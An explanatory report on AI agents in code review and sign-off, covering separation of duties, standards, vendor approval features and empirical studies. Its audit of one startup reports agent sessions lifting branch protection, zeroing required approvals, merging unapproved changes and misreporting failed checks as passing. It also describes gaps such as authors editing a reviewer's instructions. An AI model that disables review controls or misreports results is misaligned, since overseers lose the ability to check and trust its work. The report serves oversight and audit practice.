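# AI agents as participants in human review and sign-off processes

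## What review and sign-off do, and what they assume

In review and sign-off, a second person checks a piece of work before it takes effect, and the organization keeps a record of the result. Banks do this with large payments, and most companies that write software do it with changes to their code. In software, the record is usually an approval or a ticket state. An approval is a recorded statement by a reviewer's account that a change may go ahead. A ticket state is the recorded stage of a piece of work, such as "in review" or "approved", and it determines what may happen to the work next.

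Companies designed review and sign-off for people, but AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, now take part too. An authoring agent writes a change. A reviewing agent examines and comments on a change, and at some companies it can also approve or block it. Whether an approval still means what it used to depends on what companies assumed about the people involved when they designed these controls. Most of the evidence comes from software code review.

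### From ticket to release

Suppose a company's invoicing program rounds tax the wrong way, and some customers pay a cent too much. A support worker opens a ticket, which is an entry in a tracking system, to describe the problem. The ticket is marked "open" until a developer starts work on it, and then "in progress".

The developer writes the fix on a branch, a separate version of the code, so the shared version stays unchanged. The developer then opens a pull request, which proposes the change so that others can review it before anyone merges it into the shared code. The pull request shows which lines the developer added and removed, usually with a note explaining why. The ticket moves to "in review".

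Before the developer can merge, the code must pass the platform's required checks, which are automated tests. One test might compute the tax on fifty sample invoices and compare the results with known answers. A platform setting called a required-approval rule also blocks the merge until a set number of accounts other than the author's, often just one, have recorded an approval.

A colleague reads the change. Perhaps the colleague asks what happens with refunds, where the amount is negative, and the developer revises the code and adds a test. Once satisfied, the colleague approves the change, and the platform records the account, the time and the version of the code, but not how carefully the colleague read the change or what they understood. An auditor who samples changes a year later relies mostly on that record.

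After the merge, the company deploys the change, or puts the new version into service, and people may do very little from then on. *Change Management*, the published procedure of the small software company Screendesk, describes one such process. A change with final approval goes to a staging environment, a copy of the live system, where automated tests imitate users. If the tests pass, deployment to the live system starts automatically. Under this procedure, the final approval is the last decision a person makes before customers use the new code.

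The same pattern applies to more than code. GitLab's *Change Management Policy* defines changes to include creating access roles, editing configurations, modifying database structures and retiring old systems.

### What review is for

In *What Is Code Review For?*, the software developer Glyph argues that people are bad at finding defects, which most people would say is a reviewer's job. Reviewers tire, overlook faults they are not looking for, and stop noticing faults that keep recurring. Glyph would leave bugs to automated tests, security scanners and linters (programs that flag common mistakes). If a reviewer keeps meeting the same kind of bug, the tests have a gap, and closing it is worth more than catching the next instance.

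That goes somewhat too far, because a test covers only what someone thought to test, while a human reader can notice that a change solves the wrong problem or that nobody considered refunds. But Glyph is right that review also spreads knowledge. A developer new to the team learns from a reviewer that the code base already has a tool for the task, and an established team learns from a newcomer that a better one exists elsewhere. This depends on the author remembering what came up in review. Glyph holds that a language model does not learn from comments as a colleague does, even when developers keep adding instructions to a file that it reads at the start, and recommends adding automated tests in response to its errors.

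Review also deters misconduct, because a developer who considers adding a backdoor to the payment system knows that a colleague will read the code. It establishes responsibility as well, since after a failure the company can go to the person who wrote the change and the person who approved it. Both purposes require a reviewer whom the author cannot control and the company can question afterwards, but that reviewer need not be especially good at spotting bugs.

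### Separation of duties

Deterrence of this kind is much older than software. Separation of duties, the rule that no one person may both make a change and authorize it, comes from bookkeeping. A clerk who takes in customers' payments and also keeps the ledger can pocket a payment and alter the entry that would reveal it. If one clerk handles the cash and another keeps the ledger, they would have to work together to steal this way. Accountants therefore try to have different people authorize a transaction, hold the asset, and record what happened. When companies moved their ledgers onto computers, a programmer who could both rewrite the payroll program and put it into service had a similar opportunity to steal and hide the theft, and auditors applied the rule there too.

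*Segregation of Duties* (2018), a policy of Hawaii's Office of Enterprise Technology Services (ETS), states that the aim is to "prevent malicious activity without collusion". The control forces a wrongdoer to find an accomplice, but it gives little protection once the wrongdoer has one.

Auditors have traditionally expected a change to involve more people than a pull request does. Under guidance from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the system's owner authorizes a major change, the users or the owner test and approve it, and an independent person, typically a release manager, moves it into service. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong also assigns each stage to a separate part of the organization. Where deployment runs automatically, as at Screendesk, there is no release manager who could refuse the change, so the separation between people depends largely on the approval.

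### What the standards require

Companies often cite a standard to explain their approval rules. Four standards come up repeatedly, and their requirements differ considerably. Only two require a human to make the second check, and one of those doesn't apply to code.

SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls over its information systems. Business customers often ask for one before they buy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Criterion CC8.1, quoted in full in Kirkpatrick's *SOC 2 Academy* (2019), requires "the entity", meaning the company, to authorize, test, approve and implement changes to its software, data and infrastructure. Each criterion has "points of focus", which are guidance on how a company might meet it. For CC8.1, the points in AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) include a process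 for approving changes before implementation and another for emergency changes. They do not set a number of reviewers, and the point on approval does not specify that a person must give it.

The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 without changing the criteria, and firms describe the revision differently. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* presents separation of duties, which prevents people from approving or testing their own work, as one of the main updates on change management. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) lists two new points on change management, one about software patches and one about resilience, and neither concerns who approves changes. The disagreement matters less than it might because a company need not meet every point of focus, as EY also notes. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2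 Trust Services Criteria*, which maps the 2022 edition to other security controls, also lists separation of duties under CC6.3, the criterion on access by role. A company that tells its engineers "SOC 2 requires two reviewers" is usually describing a control that it chose and that its auditor then tests.

The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft update to its SOC 2 criteria that includes points of focus on AI governance, the monitoring of models and the risks of automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). If the AICPA approves the update, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, with early adoption allowed.

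The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, applies to companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States. Section 404 requires management to assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify the company's reports personally. Neither section mentions code review, but programs such as the invoicing system feed the accounts, and a careless or dishonest change to one of these programs can falsify the figures. Control frameworks describe such controls in more detail. TIBCO's *PO4.11 Segregation of Duties*, a software vendor's guide to one of them, calls for separation between the staff who develop a program and the staff who move it into production. The Act makes executives at the top of the company answerable,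 but management decides who approves a change to the invoicing program and has to be able to defend the arrangement.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary framework that helps software producers show that nobody tampered with their code. Version 1.2 of its source requirements, *Source*, has four levels. Level 1 requires little more than a modern version control system. At level 4, two or more "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Their agreement must cover the final version, so if the author edits the code during review, someone must review those edits too.

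An agent therefore cannot be one of the two people. Two people must review a change that an agent uploads from its own account, but if a developer uploads the same change from a personal account, one other person is enough, even if the agent wrote every line. SLSA lets an organization grant a permanent exception to a "trusted robot", such as a bot that moves code between repositories or Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to the outside software a project relies on. The exception requires that no one can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. A language-model agent probably does not meet this condition when a single developer writes its instructions, but SLSA does not specify whether such instructions count as part of the codebase.

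Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in hiring or in judging credit. Code review as such is not on the Act's list, but the article is useful here because it is law and specifies what a human check should consist of. Under the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 14*), providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

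When a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognizes faces at a distance, identifies someone, the article bars the organization using it from acting on the match until at least two natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Both people may come from the same organization, and one may be the system's operator, according to recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

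None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric identification, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028.

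### Five assumptions about the second person

These controls rest on five assumptions. Companies could leave most of them unstated because, with people in every role, they were roughly true.

The most basic assumption is that an account stands for one person. A required-approval rule compares accounts, so it separates duties only if different accounts belong to different people and nobody else uses them. An early version of SLSA made this link explicit by defining strong authentication as authentication that "maps back to a specific person", with a hardware security key as one example. Such a key proves at most that its owner logged in, not who or what approved the change afterwards. A program that holds a developer's credentials can leave the same entry as the developer would. Some exceptions to the one-person, one-account assumption predate agents. PCI DSS, the security standard for payment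 cards (reproduced in SECURITM's *Requirement 6.5*), lets one person in a small team act as developer and administrator through separate accounts, provided that other procedures keep that person accountable.

A second reviewer also helps only if they catch errors that the first missed. If an author and a reviewer each miss one defect in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only one in a hundred. The more their misses coincide, the closer that figure gets to one in ten. Correlated errors are mistakes that two reviewers, or an author and a reviewer, make on the same items more often than chance would predict. People make them too, for instance when both have misread the same specification. Working separately does not by itself prevent them. For its mapping of the SOC 2 criteria, Open Security Architecture had AI models rate each criterion three times, with each rater working alone,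 and kept a control when at least two of the three ratings named it. This vote filters out a mistake made by one rater, but not one made by all three.

Separation of duties also relies on motive. It deters fraud because the second person has no stake in the fraud and something to lose by joining it. This assumption fails when an author and a reviewer collude, meaning that they act together, by agreement or by a shared disposition, to pass work that an independent reviewer would stop. Colleagues can do this without bad intentions. For example, two developers with the same manager and deadline may both want a change to go out on Friday, and each will need the other's approval again next week. SLSA and Article 14 do little to prevent this, because they require two different people but not people with different interests.

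The second person must also have time to look, and reviewers often lacked that time long before AI. Glyph cites research indicating that people cannot maintain the concentration to review more than about 400 lines of code at a time. The figure is second-hand, and it describes attention rather than the number of defects missed. As a rough guide, it means a pull request of 2,000 lines would take five sittings. Reviewers tend instead to type "LGTM" ("looks good to me") under a change they have barely opened, and that approval satisfies a required-approval rule like any other. When people wrote the code, their writing speed put some limit on the reviewer's load, and authoring agents remove that limit.

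The remaining assumption is that someone will answer for the decision. A developer who approves a bad change may have to explain it to a manager, and in a serious case may lose their job. An executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report under Sarbanes-Oxley can go to prison. These consequences give people a reason to read before they approve. An agent can't lose a job or go to prison, so some person or company must be responsible for its approval, and the record does not always show which. Authority to refuse matters as much as punishment, which is presumably why Article 14 mentions authority alongside competence and training. A junior developer who cannot realistically refuse a manager's pull request provides no independent check, even with an account, a name and a job to lose.

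## Which review roles agents now fill, and how often

In order of increasing authority, a reviewing agent can comment on a change, request changes to it, block the merge, or give an approval that counts toward the required number. Agents began by commenting, and in the autumn of 2026 two large vendors offered customers agents that can approve changes.

### From comments to approvals

A reviewer on GitHub can submit a review as "Comment", "Request changes" or "Approve". Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, leaves a "Comment" review, which isn't binding, unless someone changes its settings, according to GitHub's guide to the feature. It marks lines in the pull request and often attaches replacement code, which the author can accept with a few clicks. People can see replies to Copilot's comments, but Copilot can't. When it reviews the change again, it may repeat a comment that the author has already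 resolved, even if the author explained in a reply why the code was right.

Where a repository requires approvals, a request for changes from a reviewer with write access blocks the merge until that reviewer approves or someone dismisses the request. GitHub's guide mentions a setting that lets Copilot approve pull requests but none that lets it request changes, so Copilot may be unable to block a merge even where it can approve one.

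A team can let an agent block merges by making its verdict a condition of merging, for instance by turning its review into a required check. This veto adds to the checks that people perform, and the team can still require a person's approval as well. A mistaken veto wastes time until someone overrides it, but a mistaken approval can put a defect into the shared code. Approval is the greater power because, if only one approval is required and the agent's counts, it can replace a person's review.

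### Copilot's approval

Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval satisfy the required-approval rule. The feature is off by default, and it is still in public preview and may change. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* distinguishes this approval from the "approval assessment" that now appears in every Copilot review. The assessment indicates whether Copilot judges the pull request ready, but it has no effect on merging.

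Administrators control Copilot's approvals at three levels. Enterprise administrators can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organization decide. Organization administrators can turn approvals on or off for all their repositories, pick particular ones, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators. Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so they could allow it to approve edits to the help pages but not to the tax calculation code. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval and the author has to request another review.

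Teams can write standing instructions for Copilot's code reviews in files in the repository. According to GitHub's overview of Copilot code review, Copilot reads these files from the branch under review, not from the shared version. GitHub does this so that authors can test new instructions before merging them. An author, human or agent, can therefore change Copilot's instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is about to review, which matters more once Copilot's approval counts.

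Copilot also skips some files, including package.json and others that list the outside software a program depends on. A single changed line in such a file can bring in malicious code. The review overview lists the skipped files, but this helps only if someone reads it. Administrators can presumably close both gaps by keeping instruction files and dependency files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve. On the page that explains how Copilot's approval can stand in for a teammate's, GitHub also advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

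GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a notice of 6 November, announced fields that let other software identify Copilot's reviews and comments. Companies and their auditors can now use GitHub's programming interface to separate Copilot's reviews from those by people without guessing from account names.

### Who may approve what Copilot wrote

Copilot also writes code. A developer can give a task to Copilot cloud agent, which makes the change and opens a pull request from its own account. If required-approval rules only compared accounts, the developer could approve that pull request, and the record would show an author and a separate approver even though only one person had taken part.

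In repositories that require approvals, GitHub does not count an approval from the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. *Review output from Copilot* says that a user's approval of Copilot's work doesn't count toward the required number. Another version of the page specifies that the person who requested the pull request may approve it, but someone else must also approve it before it can merge. In effect, GitHub treats the requester as a co-author, as separation of duties would suggest.

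A developer who asks Copilot for a change needs someone else to approve it, but that approver might now be Copilot. According to GitHub's overview, Copilot's approval satisfies the approval requirement just as a teammate's does, and GitHub has extended full automatic reviews to pull requests that Copilot cloud agent opens. Neither the overview nor the announcement of Copilot approvals mentions an exception for changes that Copilot wrote. If there is none, a developer in a repository that requires one approval could ask Copilot for a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it, despite the rule against approving work they requested. An organization that relies on that rule should test whether Copilot can approve its own changes before turning on Copilot approvals.

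### Claude Ship and other approving agents

On 23 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that take a pull request from review to approval. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three components, including Code Review and PR Steward. Code Review, which was already on sale, posts its findings on the pull request. PR Steward, still in beta, repairs failing checks, resolves merge conflicts and acts on review comments from people or other tools. After each push it posts a note explaining what it changed and how to undo the changes. Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge anything.

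Claude Approvals, also in beta, decides whether to approve a change. It applies a policy that the team writes in a file in the repository. For example, the policy might let Claude approve routine changes alone but require a person's sign-off for anything that touches customer logins. Anthropic compares it to a smarter version of CODEOWNERS, the GitHub file that lists who is responsible for each part of the code. The policy can use Code Review's findings or categories the team describes in plain language.

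Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* that Anthropic recommends most customers start Claude Approvals in an observe-only mode and require its approval only later. A team that requires its approval gives the agent a veto over every change, in addition to any approval power the policy grants. Developers can also type /ship to have Claude push a change, open the pull request, review it and deal with the feedback. Whether the change can then merge depends on the developer's permissions and the repository's rules.

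Pogorelec retells an example from Anthropic's own use. A customer had misread a misleading page of technical documentation. A product manager asked Claude Tag, another Anthropic agent, whether a fix was under way, and Claude Tag opened a pull request with a correction. Code Review found no reason to block it, "a documentation reviewer signed off", the change passed Claude Approvals, and it merged that evening. Pogorelec does not specify whether the documentation reviewer was a person, which is the most important detail for working out who checked the change.

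When Anthropic introduced Code Review in March 2026, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said that the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". Anthropic was by then running Code Review on nearly all of its own pull requests, and the share that received substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Eight months later, the company was selling an agent that approves pull requests. Anthropic and Meta also have systems that approve some low-risk changes to their own code.

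Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, also has an agent that can approve pull requests up to a set level of risk. A user's post on Cursor's forum, *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, describes a pull request written by another Cursor agent. The approving agent rated it low risk, and Cursor's reviewing agent, Bugbot, had passed it. The approving agent still declined it, only because Bugbot had not left a comment with the expected marker. The user could not tell whether the refusal was a bug or a deliberate safeguard.

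### Counting AI reviews of AI work

The largest count of AI reviews on agent-written code comes from Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*. They searched public GitHub activity records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and identified 2,830,284 pull requests written by AI agents. At least one AI product had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review.

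Selvanayagam and Ghaleb looked for signatures to decide who wrote or reviewed something. Account names alone are unreliable because some agents work through their user's account. They accepted two kinds of evidence. One is text that an agent adds to a pull request or comment, such as the line in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, names Claude as co-author. The other is an account that only the vendor controls, such as the one CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, uses to post its comments. They did not accept a branch name on its own, even one that began with "codex/", because any user can choose such a name. They set aside 38% of about 4.56 million candidate pull requests, nearly all because a branch name was the only evidence.

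The balance between same-product and cross-product review varies greatly by authoring agent. These are the five with the most AI-reviewed pull requests:

| Authoring agent | Pull requests with same-product review | Pull requests with cross-product review | Same-product share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 | 76.5% |
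| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 | 0.0% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 | 0.5% |

Copilot reviewing Copilot makes up four-fifths of all same-product review. Convenience probably explains much of this, since an organization that already pays for Copilot can have it review every new pull request automatically. The zero for Cursor seems more likely to come from a missing signature than from a complete absence of such reviews, because Cursor has its own reviewing agent, Bugbot.

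One product may run several models, and different products may run the same one, so a review by the same product is not necessarily a review by the same model. GitHub describes Copilot code review as using a mix of models that customers cannot choose, and since November 2026 its default setting has used three reviewer models plus another to combine their findings. Copilot's review of a Copilot change may therefore involve models that had no part in writing it. If a developer writes a change in one company's editor and another company's tool reviews it, both may be using the same model, yet Selvanayagam and Ghaleb would count the review as cross-product. They also count Google's two products, Jules and Gemini Code Assist, as different, although this affects only 117 pull requests. The 208,145 figure could therefore be higher or lower than the number of same-model reviews, which can rarely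 be counted from public records.

However, the totals are lower bounds on the number of AI reviews. Some agents leave no signature, vendors sometimes remove signatures, and developers can lose them when they squash a pull request (combine its commits into one when merging). The totals also exclude private repositories, where most companies keep their code. The true share could be higher or lower than 8.8%, because the same gaps affect both the numerator and the denominator. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb miss authoring agents more often than reviewing agents, since the main reviewing agents post from vendor accounts.

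The growth is too large for such gaps to explain. For the first quarter of 2025, the records include 40 agent-written pull requests with same-product review and 57 with cross-product review. For the third quarter, they include 57,080 with same-product review and 25,492 with cross-product review. Several of the main authoring agents appeared only in early 2025, so the starting point was bound to be near zero. At least for Copilot, nearly all of this review was commentary, because the records end more than four months before Copilot could give an approval that counted.

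Comment counts give no sign that products go easy on their own work. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on pull requests it had written and 1.49 on those from other products. Devin and Amazon Q showed proportionally similar gaps, while Codex showed almost no gap. A minority of pull requests with very many comments accounts for most of the difference. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb draw no causal conclusion because the two groups also differ in size, language and type of project. More comments also do not necessarily mean a stricter review.

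### Whether people take part

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not see whether a person had reviewed the same changes. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) checked for human review in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, using 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the public dataset AIDev. All came from repositories with at least 100 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. Of the pull requests, 20,621 had no recorded review and another 7,625 had been reviewed only by agents, so 28,246 (84%) had no recorded human participation.

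People and agents both reviewed 4,034 of the 12,975 reviewed pull requests, or 31.09%. The paper's table gives this figure, but its text mistakenly gives 40.34%. The error does not affect the 84% figure, which follows from the counts.

Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without review comments as unreviewed, though they acknowledge that a maintainer may have read or even approved it without writing anything. The 84% with "no recorded human participation" may therefore include changes that a person examined carefully. The remaining 16% includes pull requests where people wrote only "LGTM" or told an agent to fix a failing test, so it can't be read as a count of careful reviews. Of the human comments on agent-written pull requests, 28% were instructions to agents.

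In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues found that 69.9% of the agent-written ones and 69.2% of the human-written ones lacked recorded human participation, so people do not appear to neglect agents' work in particular. Their counts imply that about 90% of agent-written pull requests in the other repositories lacked it, so much of the overall 84% reflects the kind of project. Some of those other repositories may be one-person projects where the owner runs an agent and merges its output, though the study did not examine that.

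In the shared repositories, among pull requests that received any review, people alone reviewed 25% of the human-written ones and 8% of the agent-written ones. Instructions to agents made up 26% of human comments on agents' work and under 2% of human comments on people's work. Some of the comments a dashboard would count as human review are therefore developers instructing the agent that wrote the code.

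### What engineers report

Neither study could examine companies' private repositories, for which the available evidence is mostly survey responses. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells review that is separate from the authoring agent, so it benefits if customers worry about agents that check their own work.

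Of the same respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. However, 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 14% said their organizations have clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and apply them consistently.

The survey also asked who is accountable for a change when one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. This process does not require a person to approve anything, so the second answer may show how strongly people still associate approval with a human.

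### Why the figures differ

The 8.8%, 84% and 47% figures measure different things. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted agent-written pull requests that an identifiable AI product had reviewed. Duma and colleagues counted those with no trace of human involvement, most of which had no AI review either. LeadDev's respondents described their organizations, and an organization counts the same whether its agents review every change or only a few. Suppose 100 companies each produce the same number of agent-written pull requests, and 47 of them have agents review a tenth of theirs. A survey of the companies would report 47%, but only 4.7% of the pull requests would have had agent review.

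How often agents review pull requests also depends on which repositories a study samples. In Duma and colleagues' sample, agents had reviewed 11,659 of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests (35%), alone or alongside people. That is four times the share that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found across public GitHub. Popular projects are probably more likely to install reviewing agents, and the two teams also identified agents differently.

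A similar explanation applies to the apparent conflict between 82% of respondents reporting manual review and 84% of pull requests showing no human participation. A developer who reads a change on screen and merges it without commenting would report this as manual review in a survey, but Duma and colleagues would find no trace of the review. Respondents may also overstate how much their colleagues read.

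Survey results also conflict. In April 2026, LeadDev reported that 28% of respondents to another of its surveys used AI tools for code review, up from 17% in 2025. Having agents review code they wrote is one form of AI code review, so in a single sample the 47% figure for that practice could not exceed the 28% figure for AI review overall. Use could have risen that much in seven months, but it is at least as likely that the later survey reached heavier users of AI, or that people answer differently when asked about their organization instead of themselves.

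## Approvals that agents submit through a person's account

Copilot approves pull requests from its own account, so anyone reading the history can tell its approval from a colleague's. But many coding agents have no account of their own. A developer starts the agent on a computer already logged in to GitHub, and the agent uses that login to push code, open pull requests and, if nothing stops it, approve them. Because the request is valid and comes from the developer's account, GitHub records the approval as the developer's.

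Suppose a team lead has an agent that submits approvals through the lead's account. On Monday the lead reads a colleague's pull request and tells the agent to approve it. On Tuesday, while the lead is in a meeting, the agent reads another pull request and approves it unprompted. GitHub records the lead's account, the revision (the exact version of the code), the word "approved" and the time in both cases, so nobody can tell from the entries which change the lead decided to approve.

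*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) tests such evidence by imagining a twin world in which no person gave the approval. If the records would look the same there, they cannot establish that a person approved. The paper recommends relying on records from a system outside the agent's control, such as an authorization server that another team runs. GitHub seems to fit that description, but the paper's model also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's holder, which is false when an agent has the login. GitHub's entry for Tuesday correctly identifies the account but doesn't show who decided to approve.

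### Bashi AI's team and its rule

The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), an audit of twelve weeks of development at a single London startup, Bashi AI, where Manji is the technical lead. Bashi AI builds software that helps credit funds analyse borrowers, and it handles confidential financial documents. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protects those documents, so the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. It chose approvals by someone other than a change's author as its evidence that it controls changes.

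The engineering team has three people. Manji set priorities, wrote the briefs that started agent sessions, and either decided whether to accept changes or delegated those decisions. Two engineers reviewed pull requests and wrote code, using agents themselves. All the agents were sessions of Claude Code.

Manji ran many sessions in parallel, in four roles. An orchestrator kept the list of active work, briefed other sessions and ran the merges. A project-management session examined the engineers' pull requests before Manji did and submitted approvals. Each "lane" session built one thing, such as a feature, in a separate working copy of the code. Any session could start "workers" for a single step. No agent had its own GitHub identity. Manji's sessions used Manji's login, which had permission to open, approve and merge pull requests and to change the settings that restricted merging.

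GitHub calls those settings branch protection. On two branches, main (the shared code) and production (the code that customers use), they required changes to pass a check named "test" and to be approved from an account other than the author's. Anything that reached production deployed automatically. The settings did not cover the working branches where agents built changes.

Two scripts automated the rule. The project-management session ran one that used Manji's account to approve a pull request if every check on its latest revision had passed. The orchestrator ran another that took a list of approved pull requests, brought each up to date with main, waited for the required check and then merged the pull request.

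### Testing each merge

Manji collected all 786 pull requests that merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. The main results exclude 63 that were opened by a bot that updates outside software. Manji then compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of Claude Code sessions, looking for the commands that had opened, approved or merged each pull request. The transcripts went back only to 14 September because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. In a hand check of 30 matches between commands and GitHub events, 29 were correct.

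For each merge, Manji tested whether the evidence that the rule called for existed at the time. In plain steps:

1. Take the last revision of the pull request before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that revision, from an account other than the author's, that came before the merge. Use only each reviewer's latest review, and ignore approvals that GitHub has dismissed.
3. Among the runs of the required check on that revision, including reruns, take the last one to start before the merge.
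4. Confirm that this run succeeded and finished before the merge.

A merge passes only if the merged version has both an approval and a successful test run. Suppose a reviewer approves a change at 10:00, the author adds a line at 10:05, the tests pass at 10:10 and the change merges at 10:11. This merge does not pass, because the reviewer approved the version without the added line.

Bashi AI's branch protection would have dismissed that approval and blocked the merge, so every merge into a protected branch should pass the test. The test is useful because it does not assume the protection worked. It finds merges made while someone had switched protection off, merges into branches that never had it, and merges where a tool misreported a result. Checking all 786 pull requests takes only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could easily run the test every night.

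| Period | Merges | Approval of the merged revision | Check passed on it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, main only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

During setup, administrators could merge without an approval, and they usually did. From 3 October the rule held without exception on main.

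### The 71 merges

All 263 of those merges had a valid approval. For 192 of them, it came from an engineer's account. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and the transcripts show that an agent session submitted it each time. On 57 of the 71, the engineer's change also carried a marker of agent work, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. GitHub's record shows those 57 changes as one person checking another's work, but it is certain only that an agent helped with each change and an agent submitted the approval.

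The 71 were intentional, since Manji had set up the process to work this way. From 28 September to the cutoff, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, and a session submitted each approval. The same account made 317 of the 332 merges in that period, and Manji traced all but seven of those 317 to an agent command or script.

Some of these 71 approvals passed on Manji's own decision. Manji left the others to sessions instructed to review adversarially, that is, to look for reasons to reject the change. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell who decided each one. It would be wrong to report all 71 as changes that no person decided on; the true number is presumably between zero and 71.

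It would also be wrong to assume that the other 192 approvals were human decisions. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so 71 is a minimum count of the approvals that agents submitted. In a short survey, one engineer described using review agents that read the change, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the findings and decides what to post.

Colleagues could not reliably tell either when an agent had prepared a pull request that came from another person's account. Manji asked both engineers whether they know when this happens, and on a five-point scale of agreement, one answered 2 and the other 3. Manji associated 657 of the 786 pull requests with agents, but only 229 carried an explicit marker, which was voluntary. Manji inferred the rest because they came from the lead's account, and transcripts confirmed 330 of the 342 that they could cover.

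By the cutoff, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, and Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to draw samples from production. An auditor with only GitHub's records would conclude that the technical lead had approved these merges. Manji plans to disclose the practice in the system description that Bashi AI gives the auditor.

### Where the rule did not hold

The login that let a session approve changes also let it suspend the approval rule. On 25 September, one session extended the rule to administrators at 12:59. About an hour later, another session lifted it. That session and its workers then merged nine pull requests as administrators before restoring the rule at 16:19. None of the ten pull requests merged that day had an approval.

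On 29 September a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. From 30 September, during urgent security work, scripts removed the restriction on administrators before each merge and restored it right after. The team had logged this work as an emergency change, so the exceptions were deliberate. Still, 17 merges into protected branches had no prior approval. Thirteen were approved afterwards and four never were. An auditor would treat those two groups differently, because an emergency procedure can allow late approval. Every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session, though the transcripts could not capture changes that a person made on GitHub's website.

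With protection off, the merge script was the only remaining safeguard, and on 1 October it failed. After someone or something reran a failed job, the script read a summary of each pull request's status instead of the required check on the latest revision. It treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests, and the change log listed all four as passing. Three had failed the required check, and the check had not started on the fourth. The failing test depended on the date and also failed on main, so the changes themselves may have been harmless. Manji's team changed the script to look up the required check.

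The fastest incident broke no rules. Agents had built a redesign of the product's screens as a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. On 14 October, an engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review for each. The orchestrator then used a single command to merge the top seven downwards, one into the next, in 58 seconds.

Each of these merges added a commit to the pull request below, so when the command reached that pull request, its approval applied to an older revision and tests had not started on the new revision. Six of the seven merges failed Manji's test for this reason. Nothing blocked them because they went into unprotected working branches. The tests started 8 to 11 minutes later, and all passed. The combined change, 1,325 lines across 56 files, still had to enter main through the bottom pull request. GitHub dismissed the old approval on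 that pull request, and the engineer approved it again before the merge.

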